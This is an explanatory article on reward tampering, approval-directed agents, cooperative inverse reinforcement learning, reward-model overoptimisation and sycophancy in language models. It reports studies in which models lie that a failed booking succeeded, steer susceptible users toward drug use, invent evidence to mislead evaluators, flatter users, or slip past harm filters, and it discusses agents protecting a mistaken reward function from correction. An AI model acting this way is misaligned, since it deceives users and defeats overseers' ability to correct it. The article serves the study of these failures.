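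*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, March 2026) explains that approval-direction applies to a person's evaluations the same fix that designers use for utility functions. An agent that maximises the output of a utility function will edit the function, so designers have it evaluate plans with the current function. Similarly, an agent that maximises a person's evaluation will deceive or manipulate the person, so designers have it judge plans by how the person would evaluate them now. A plan to brainwash the user then scores low, because the user has not yet been brainwashed into approving of it.

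### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. The agent can change the reward function, either directly or through the feedback that trains it, or it can give the function false information. In a hypothetical example of the second kind, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.

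The method is to draw a diagram with arrows showing which variables can affect which others. The agent may have something to gain by influencing a variable, but only if a chain of arrows runs from an action through that variable to the reward.

They illustrate the results with a small grid world, in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and receives the reward

$$R = w_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal}) + w_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal}).$$

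The user wants diamonds and no rocks, which calls for weights of +1 and −1. By mistake, the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent walks over the user's square, she corrects the weights. If it walks over the squares that hold the weights, it can flip them itself. The best strategy depends on how the agent evaluates plans:

| How the agent evaluates plans | What it does |
|---|---|
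| Predicts the reward it will receive | Sets both weights to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward function, and foresees that a changed function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Uses its present reward function, and plans as if the function would never change | Accepts the user's correction and gathers diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what she wants | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |

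The formulas for a reward maximiser and for an agent that uses its present reward function differ only in a subscript. At time $k$, the reward maximiser adds up future rewards $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ is the reward function's weights at time $t$. The other agent adds up $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, using its current weights. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for agents that can rewrite their own code.

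Under this solution, the agent that gathers rocks has no reason to flip the weights, but it does have a reason to protect a mistaken function from correction. An assistant that scored plans by its current idea of a good flood report might likewise steer the user away from giving feedback. Planning as if the function would never change removes that motive, but an agent that plans this way can't prepare for a correction it should expect and does nothing to protect the function from accidents.

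Using the present function also does not stop an agent from falsifying the function's inputs. In another version of the grid world, the agent can see only four squares and can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A reward function that counts diamonds in the camera image will count the fake ones, even if the agent sticks to that function. Similarly, in the example of the four plans, the observation-utility agent ignores the log because its utility function depends on the user's satisfaction. If the function depended on the log instead, the agent would alter the log.

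In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that taped a diamond to its own lens would know that the goal area is empty, so it would get no reward. Everitt and colleagues note that this works only if the function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and if the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

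Everitt and colleagues' guarantees hold however capable the agent becomes, but only under stated assumptions. One is that nobody else reacts to the agent's reward function. If others could inspect it, the agent might change its reward function to convince them that it would cooperate. The analysis also doesn't address how to specify a good reward function, which is most of the problem with the flood report.

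The analysis also describes what an agent would gain by tampering, but a real system must be capable enough to find and use the opportunity. In the 2021 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues wrote that the agents of the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. That is harder to assume now, after METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which extracted the expected answer from source code it was not supposed to use.

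### Treating behaviour as evidence

The agent that went straight to the user had no fixed reward function to protect. It was trying to do what she wanted, and her correction helped it learn what that was. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the best-known design of this kind, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour, assuming that she acts more or less optimally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using it for value learning. The first is that a robot that observes its owner getting coffee in the morning could learn to seek coffee for itself, when she wants it to bring coffee to her. Giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising *her* reward easily fixes this. The second flaw is the assumption that she acts optimally, because making coffee efficiently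 is a poor way to teach somebody to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, and a good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

CIRL therefore treats the problem as a game for two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and a parameter $\theta$ that describes her preferences. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates it when she acts:

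$$P(\theta \mid a^H) \propto P(a^H \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and each staple is worth $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

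Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she does what is best on her own turn, she makes two staples. A robot that expects this will conclude that $\theta$ is somewhere below 0.5, use the average, 0.25, as its estimate, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

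So a person who wants the robot to understand her should not always act as she would if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot estimated the reward better and performed better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that aimed only for the highest reward. Algorithms produced both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach this way.

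Finding the best pair of strategies takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced it to a standard planning problem with a single decision-maker but a very large set of possible actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person already knows $\theta$ to cut the complexity by an exponential factor. It also relaxes the assumption that she is perfectly rational. The calculation still assumes that the two players agreed on their strategies in advance, which a robot and a real user have not done. Hadfield-Menell's thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), studies a related game in which the person's actions serve only as a code. The pair can learn as fast as possible if the robot interprets the code correctly, but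 can do arbitrarily badly if it doesn't.

For the report assistant, $\theta$ might describe how much the user cares about accuracy compared with brevity. Altering the log would not change $\theta$, so the assistant would gain nothing by doing it. It may not gain anything by hiding the error either. If its model of the user includes that she can't see the error, her high rating is no evidence that she likes reports with errors. Such an assistant could choose the unfamiliar method or, better, explain it to her first and see how she reacts. Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows that uncertainty about what a person wants gives a system a reason to seek that person's supervision.

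All of this depends on $P(a^H \mid \theta)$, the assistant's model of how the user's behaviour reflects what she values. If the model assumes that she notices every error, the assistant will read her nine out of ten as approval of the draft, error included, and write more like it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the assistant can't learn this model from data within the game, because it never observes $\theta$ or the true reward. The designers have to supply the model, which requires an account of how people make mistakes. They also have to include everything she cares about. Hadfield-Menell shows that if the robot's model of her preferences leaves something out, it can keep taking suboptimal actions no matter how long it watches her.

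Everitt and colleagues add that an agent that values information about the user may go too far to get it, for example by forcefully interrogating her. They also discuss an agent that acts on a prediction of the feedback she would have given if it had followed some harmless fixed policy. Under their assumptions, this agent's only reason to influence her actual feedback is to make it a better guide to that hypothetical feedback, so it too may go too far to get information. It may also ignore a correction that she would not have made under the harmless policy.

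### What people labelled a bridge

Collecting more judgements may not overcome the problem of an imperfect model of the user. Demski illustrates why with an example in which designers want to teach a system to build bridges by showing it scenes that people have labelled as successful or unsuccessful bridge-building.

The simplest approach is to train a classifier to recognise a bridge in the system's camera images. The system can then fool the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The designers could add examples of this trick labelled "not a bridge", but they can't anticipate every trick, particularly if the system keeps learning after they have stopped training the classifier.

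A better approach is for the system to first learn a model of the physical world, trained only for prediction, and then learn which physical situations count as building a bridge. A new trick with a screen should then fail because the model contains a screen and no bridge. If the model later changes, the system can relearn the category from the original examples.

But the system's model of the world also includes the people who did the labelling. "A bridge" is one hypothesis that explains their labels. Another is "a situation that people recorded as an example for this system and labelled a bridge". The second hypothesis fits every label by definition. If the labellers looked at 1,000 scenes and made three mistakes, "a bridge" fits 997 labels and "labelled a bridge" fits all 1,000. In terms of probabilities, given the data $D$,

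$$\frac{P(\text{labelled a bridge} \mid D)}{P(\text{a bridge} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{labelled a bridge})}{P(D \mid \text{a bridge})} \times \frac{P(\text{labelled a bridge})}{P(\text{a bridge})}.$$

The first ratio on the right is never below 1, so further labels can't favour the hypothesis the designers intended. They also can't rule out the wrong hypothesis, because a counterexample would have to be a scene that people labelled both a bridge and not a bridge. The system might still start with a strong preference for "a bridge", perhaps because that is the simpler idea. But that preference would come from the system's prior assumptions, not from the labels, and Demski regards the wrong hypothesis as simple too.

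The flood report has the same problem. "A good report" and "a report with a high rating in the log" fit the user's past ratings equally well until she makes a mistake, after which the second fits better. An assistant that settled on the second would end up wireheading, even though its designers built it to evaluate plans with its own present utility function.

Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases, such as a world in which a bridge crosses a river but nobody is around to label anything. If they say that this counts as building a bridge, their answer separates the two hypotheses, because that world has no labels. The user could similarly judge a report in a story where no one ever rates it. Demski says he isn't sure exactly how this should work. It requires the system to explain its hypotheses in terms that people understand, which he calls a "pandora's box" of its own. A modified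 version of the wrong hypothesis might also still fit people's answers, if it refers to whatever they say when asked about imaginary cases.

### Christiano's case for approval-direction

Paul Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur doesn't have to give a complete account of what is good, and most of the time Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, because Arthur predicts his ratings.

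One advantage of approval-direction is that Hugh only needs a view about what to do next, whereas judging an outcome might require him to understand the whole future that follows from it. Approval-direction also commits the designers to very little. Arthur can change his own design, or even his overseer, if Hugh approves, whereas a machine with the wrong goal may never correct it.

Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to fail more gracefully. If Hugh is tired and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, and somebody will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because people would otherwise stop it. Christiano allows that this contrast is weaker if Hugh carelessly approves of actions that conceal problems.

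Hugh's ratings still have to reflect how bad a mistake would be, as well as which action is best. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it is safe. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and any other action 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh could prevent this by rating caution almost as highly as driving when the bridge is safe. If he gave it 0.995, staying put would have an expected rating of about 0.995, and Arthur would choose it over driving.

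### Two objections

One of the two problems Demski raises with approval-directed agents is how to trust the learned model of the user. Byrnes explains why such a model is necessary. A person considers several plans a second, and an AI system doing a useful amount of work might consider billions or trillions. No one could inspect them all, and many would be in terms that people can't read. The system therefore needs a model to stand in for the user as it plans, and the model's evaluations may differ from hers.

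Christiano replies that a capable AI system should be good at predicting people's approval, and that even a weak one could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. When Arthur is unsure, Hugh would approve of being consulted. In high-stakes settings, Hugh should sometimes require consultation even when Arthur is confident, in case Arthur is wrong. This would catch many ordinary misunderstandings, but it offers less reassurance about a model that is confidently wrong in cases nobody thought to check.

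Christiano is least comfortable with teaching Arthur what approval means by examples alone. A clever enough Arthur would work out that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh later enters as the rating, much as the bridge-building system could settle on the labels. Unlike a reward maximiser, Arthur would not try to manipulate those entries. But someone other than Hugh might enter them, and Arthur would then follow that person's instructions. Christiano thinks the idea is promising but says he wouldn't want to use it when the stakes are high.

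Christiano's *In defense of maximization* considers a related worry, that an agent searching for the action with the highest approval may find one that Hugh has misunderstood, or an argument that exploits his weaknesses. In an extreme case, viewing the proposal could compromise his computer. Christiano answers that judging actions instead of outcomes leaves fewer opportunities for this. Other AI systems could also point out the flaws in a proposal, and weaker ones could screen it before Hugh looks. In the four-plan example, a second assistant could make the complete description more realistic by telling the user about the hidden error, provided the assistant is honest and able to find it.

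The other objection is that approval-directed agents will lose out to systems that plan ahead. Christiano accepts that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good rather than the moves that are actually good. Byrnes gives the example of an AI system inventing new technology and considering whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. A model of the current user can't evaluate that idea, because the user doesn't know what the phrase means.

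Christiano answers that the imagined Hugh can have much more time and help than the real one. He can spend hours on a decision that Arthur has to make in a moment. He can use powerful computers and many assistants, and an earlier approval-directed system can help him oversee a stronger one. He can also judge small steps, such as which line of play to examine next, so that the whole system plays far better than he does. With an afternoon and a good explanation, the user might raise her rating of the unfamiliar method from four to eight. This approach replaces her present approval with the approval she would give after reflection, and somebody has to decide how much reflection to allow.

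Christiano is cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones. He thinks the most important open question is whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent that doesn't pursue goals internally. To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur might have to plan his own calculations, and that planning could be goal-directed. Christiano suggests that Hugh's approval could also guide these internal steps, down to the level where the program just follows its instructions.

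*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that puts part of this idea into practice. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for rewards that come later. If a system first gets access to the log and then alters it, training reinforces both steps. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward $r^I$ and an overseer's estimate $r^A$ of how much the step improves future prospects:

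$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

The system's reward for getting access to the log now depends only on what the overseer thinks of that action. If she sees no good reason for it, training gives the system no reason to do it, even if it would have led to more reward later. The system can still learn plans that take many steps, as long as she can see the point of each one. It can also exploit a mistake within a single step, which the method's designers consider easier to deal with. The drawback, which Christiano and Demski discuss, is that the system's foresight is partly limited to hers.

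### Imagined approval and human pride

Byrnes doesn't expect Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Christiano's proposed training scheme for approval-directed agents, to work very well. But he thinks the idea behind the agents may be worth saving, because people sometimes behave in a similar way.

His example is a man called Alex, who takes pride in being honest and greatly admires Hugh, who thinks honesty is important. A few words of approval from Hugh would mean a great deal to Alex, but he would not want to get them by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. Although the trick would impress the real Hugh, the Hugh that Alex imagines while considering the plan is appalled by it, so the plan feels bad to Alex before he has done anything.

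In Byrnes's account, the imagined Hugh evaluates Alex's plans, as an approval-directed agent's model of the user would. Byrnes attributes the feeling to Approval Reward, a hypothetical innate drive that makes people feel good when they think they are the kind of person that someone they admire would want them to be. Alex may still deceive Hugh if other considerations outweigh this feeling. Byrnes claims only that a general intelligence can have such a motive, because some people do.

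Commenters on the post question how much this proves. One suggests that Alex might be honest because Hugh would turn against him if he learned the truth, in which case Alex's honesty depends on the risk of being found out. Byrnes had already replied to another reader that some people act on their self-image even when they are sure that nobody will ever find out, or sure that the people they care about most will despise them for it.

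That other reader had raised a more basic doubt: if the approval Alex imagines differs from what is actually good, no feedback loop seems to correct it. In Byrnes's own examples, the admired figure could be a cartoon character or Jesus, who can't tell Alex that he has misunderstood. Byrnes answers that the post contains no plan for making AI safe, and that he studies such motives to learn how they work, not to copy them directly into a machine. He also thinks these motives grow out of a lifetime of other people's real approval.

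An assistant's designers could make this kind of correction by having its user regularly rate some of its plans and using the ratings to update its model of her. But by then she would have been reading the assistant's reports for some time, and any false beliefs she had formed from them would affect her ratings too.

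## What happens when systems are trained to please their judges?

Even if the user's values never change and she always wants accurate flood reports, training can reward the assistant for an inaccurate one. She may lack information, for example if a draft cites a drainage survey that doesn't exist and she has no time to check. She may be biased towards drafts that agree with her about the flood walls. Or she may judge every draft she sees correctly, but the reward model gives a high score to an unusual kind of draft she never saw.

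Let $V$ be the mark she would give a draft with full information and no bias, $J$ the mark she actually gives, and $\hat r$ the reward model's prediction. The total error is then

$$\hat r - V = (\hat r - J) + (J - V).$$

Collecting more of her marks can shrink the reward model's error, $\hat r - J$, but not her own error, $J - V$, which even a perfect reward model would copy. Her own error can come from missing information or from bias, which need different remedies. Someone can show her that the survey doesn't exist, but a person who likes agreement may still like it once she has all the facts.

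### How optimisation finds a reward model's errors

A fairly accurate reward model can still mislead training, because optimisation selects for high scores and some high scores are mistakes. Suppose the score $\hat X$ of each draft is its true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a draft with score $\hat x$:

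$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, a draft that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. A higher score still means higher expected quality, so more optimisation would never make the drafts worse on average. Quality can fall only if the errors are larger for the kinds of drafts that optimisation favours. For example, suppose the longer answer was usually the better one in the comparisons, so the reward model learned to give longer answers higher scores. The policy can then write answers far longer than any that people compared.

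Gao and colleagues measured the effect with models from the GPT-3 family. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest.

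The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept climbing. The formulas that fit the gold score use a distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from where they started:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects how fast the score improves at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the reward model's errors lower it. Each method has its own values. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, or about 150 responses to choose from. With about 22,000 responses, $d$ rises to 3 and the score falls to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested its predictions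 for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Training on more comparisons also helped, though models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early. Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds of collection and training adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final score in reinforcement learning.

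The gold model's scores counted as the truth in this experiment, so $J = V$ by construction. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the further error that arises when people choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

### What more judgements can buy

Researchers have since found patterns similar to these 2022 results with newer methods and models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

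A more recent successor asks how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as picking a response from a large pool whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average improvement $\Delta$ satisfies

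$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of the pool that is relevant to a given prompt. The $K$ is there because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best responses. The logarithm comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a particular prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Developers should therefore let $K$ grow about as fast as $\log(pM)$. A smaller $K$ wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

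Extra comparisons soon add very little. Increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take roughly 130 billion comparisons. In experiments over that 600 to 300,000 range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, the best gold score rose almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, though for the smallest reward model $\log M$ fitted about as well.

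The same trend appeared when Aouad and colleagues added enough random noise to reverse about a third of the judge's verdicts. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias towards agreement doesn't, because it always favours the same kind of answer. The experiments used no human judges and selected from existing responses instead of training a new policy.

### Convincing without being correct

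Someone with three minutes to judge a long answer lacks information she could find with more time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training exploits this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count how often people approved wrong ones:

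| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model from general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they don't seem to have become careless. After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few tests evaluators typically tried.

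These figures now deserve much less weight. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The evaluators in the original study did approve more wrong answers, but those answers may have come from models whose training was faulty. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

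### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, noticed a problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

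In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

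An invented example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 7 and a flattering one 5, while users' thumbs ratings score them 5 and 8. Let $w$ be the weight on the thumbs ratings and $1 - w$ the weight on the main signal. The flattering answer wins when $3w > 2(1 - w)$, which means $w > 0.4$. Below that weight, the thumbs ratings do no visible harm and may be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

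OpenAI described this as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's checks before launch mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users liked it in a trial, and OpenAI followed the users' judgement. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users' preference for agreement had distorted the reward, it would have distorted the trial in the same direction.

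### Sycophancy in current models

GPT-4o was not the only sycophantic model. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison in which 11 models protected the user's self-image more often than people did, by 45 percentage points on average. When given a moral conflict, the models sided with the user in 48% of cases, whichever side the user was on.

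Older figures aren't directly comparable. In 2023, Laban and colleagues found that asking "are you sure?" made models change their answers 46% of the time, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which recounts that result, warns that sycophancy scores depend on how the test words the user's message, and that they often come from an automated judge that nobody has checked against people's perceptions. *SWAY* (2026) reports that models respond considerably more sycophantically to statements than to questions.

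Researchers also disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on judgements. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a training signal that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. Perez and colleagues found it in models that had only learned to predict text, but a writer known as nostalgebraist could not reproduce this with OpenAI's models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* attributes part of the confusion to measuring sycophancy by counting changed answers. A model whose confidence falls from 95% to 60% when the user objects will keep its answer, while one whose confidence falls from 55% to 45% will change it, even though the objection affected it much less. The later stages of training mostly alter how confident a model is before the user objects. The paper also cites a comparison of 17 models in which training on preferences increased sycophancy,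 while larger size and training in reasoning increased resistance to it.

Experiments suggest why users' ratings don't correct the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* summarises work in which people who talked to agreeable models became more extreme and more certain in their views, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. Yet they judged the sycophantic answers to be better, trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts, in which sycophantic AI made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

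Even a careful reasoner can be misled in this way. Suppose the user thinks there is a 50% chance that a flood wall is sound, and the assistant shows her five documents that suggest it is. If each document is twice as likely to turn up when the wall is sound, the odds go from 1:1 to 32:1, and she should now be about 97% sure. But if the assistant chose the documents because they agreed with her, and could have found five of them either way, she should still be at 50%. She will then give a high mark to the next draft that calls the wall sound, even though she wants accuracy as much as before.

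### Two users in a hundred

A system with information about its judge can do more than agree with them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In each round of training, the model held conversations, the simulated users gave feedback, and the next version learned from the best and worst conversations.

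In one setting, the model tried to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error brought bad ratings. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot about topics such as drug use, and rated it well if it supported what they already wanted to do. The chatbot had started out with safety training and behaved well almost everywhere, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them.

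Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also tried a population in which only 2% of users would. The model learned to encourage drug use among those users and give everyone else suitable advice. Treating all users the same way would have scored lower, because the other 98% gave better ratings for good advice. The model told the groups apart by their background descriptions, which portrayed susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The same pattern appeared when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

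Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected these changes, and detected none when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they acknowledge that some were unrealistic. The models are also small by current standards, though larger ones of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it does so in products. That depends partly on how much information the system has about its judge. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A personal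 assistant may have months of conversation with the user who judges it, so it could learn tricks that work on that particular person.

### The reward engineering problem

A smarter judge seems an obvious remedy. Christiano examined how far it could go in what he calls the reward engineering problem, a name he takes from Dewey. An agent A acts, and an evaluation procedure gives its behaviour a reward between 0 and 1. The procedure can consult a judge H as often as necessary, and H is smarter than A and makes good decisions. The problem is to design the procedure so that A gets the most reward by behaving well.

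The simplest design has H rate what A did. Let $G$ be how good the behaviour really is, and let $I_A$ and $I_H$ be what the agent and the judge know. If H knows everything that A knows, and estimates $G$ without bias, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid I_H]\;\big|\; I_A\big] = \mathbb{E}[G \mid I_A].$$

The left side is the rating A should expect from H, and the right side is A's own estimate of how good the behaviour is. Whatever maximises one also maximises the other, so A can't expect to gain by misleading H.

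But even a smarter H may not know everything A knows, because A knows how it produced its own action. Christiano's example is an agent that has to draw an original picture and instead alters an existing one. The agent needs to look at only one picture to copy it, but H would have to compare the result with every existing picture to rule out copying. The report assistant could similarly adapt another city's flood report and change the names, and an expert far more capable than the assistant might not notice.

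The judge, H, could instead demonstrate the task for the agent, A, to imitate. Christiano imagines an H who stacks blocks quickly and whose tower stays up 99% of the time. A is clumsier, and its tower always falls when it builds that fast. A should build slowly, but H never does, so A will probably copy H's speed and fail. A could also infer a reward function from H's behaviour, but if H always builds perfect towers, A gets little evidence about whether a short, stable tower is better than a tall, shaky one. If the inferred function scores A's behaviour directly, it also has to detect copied pictures, just as H would.

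Christiano thinks it more promising for A to give H the missing information. If A looked at a particular picture while drawing, the designers can tell H which one. If A memorised the picture during training, the designers may have to train A to point out the resemblance. But an honest explanation sometimes lowers the rating, so a system whose reward is the rating learns to leave out what the judge most needs to know.

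### Help for the judge

A judge could get help from another model's critique, from breaking the task into parts that are easier to check, or from tools that examine the system's internal workings. In 2024, Wen and colleagues observed that most research on such help, apart from Saunders and colleagues' work on critiques, had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Results so far are mixed.

Rubrics break a judgement into smaller ones. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger judge applied rubrics far more accurately but still missed faults that the rubrics left out. Judging the flood report piece by piece would have the same limit. Checking every citation would reveal that the drainage survey was invented, but not that the report lacked a chapter it needed.

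Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation with a simulated user and remove it from the training data if it judged that the assistant had behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and began talking users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at recognising this than the lies, and real users might be too.

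Tools that examine a model's internal activity have also performed poorly. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity. An earlier version had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at detecting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On the models from their own RLHF experiments, the probe did little better than chance, though the bugs in that training make the result hard to generalise. Reading a model's written reasoning may not help either, since the therapy models in the simulated-user experiments almost always justified their harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

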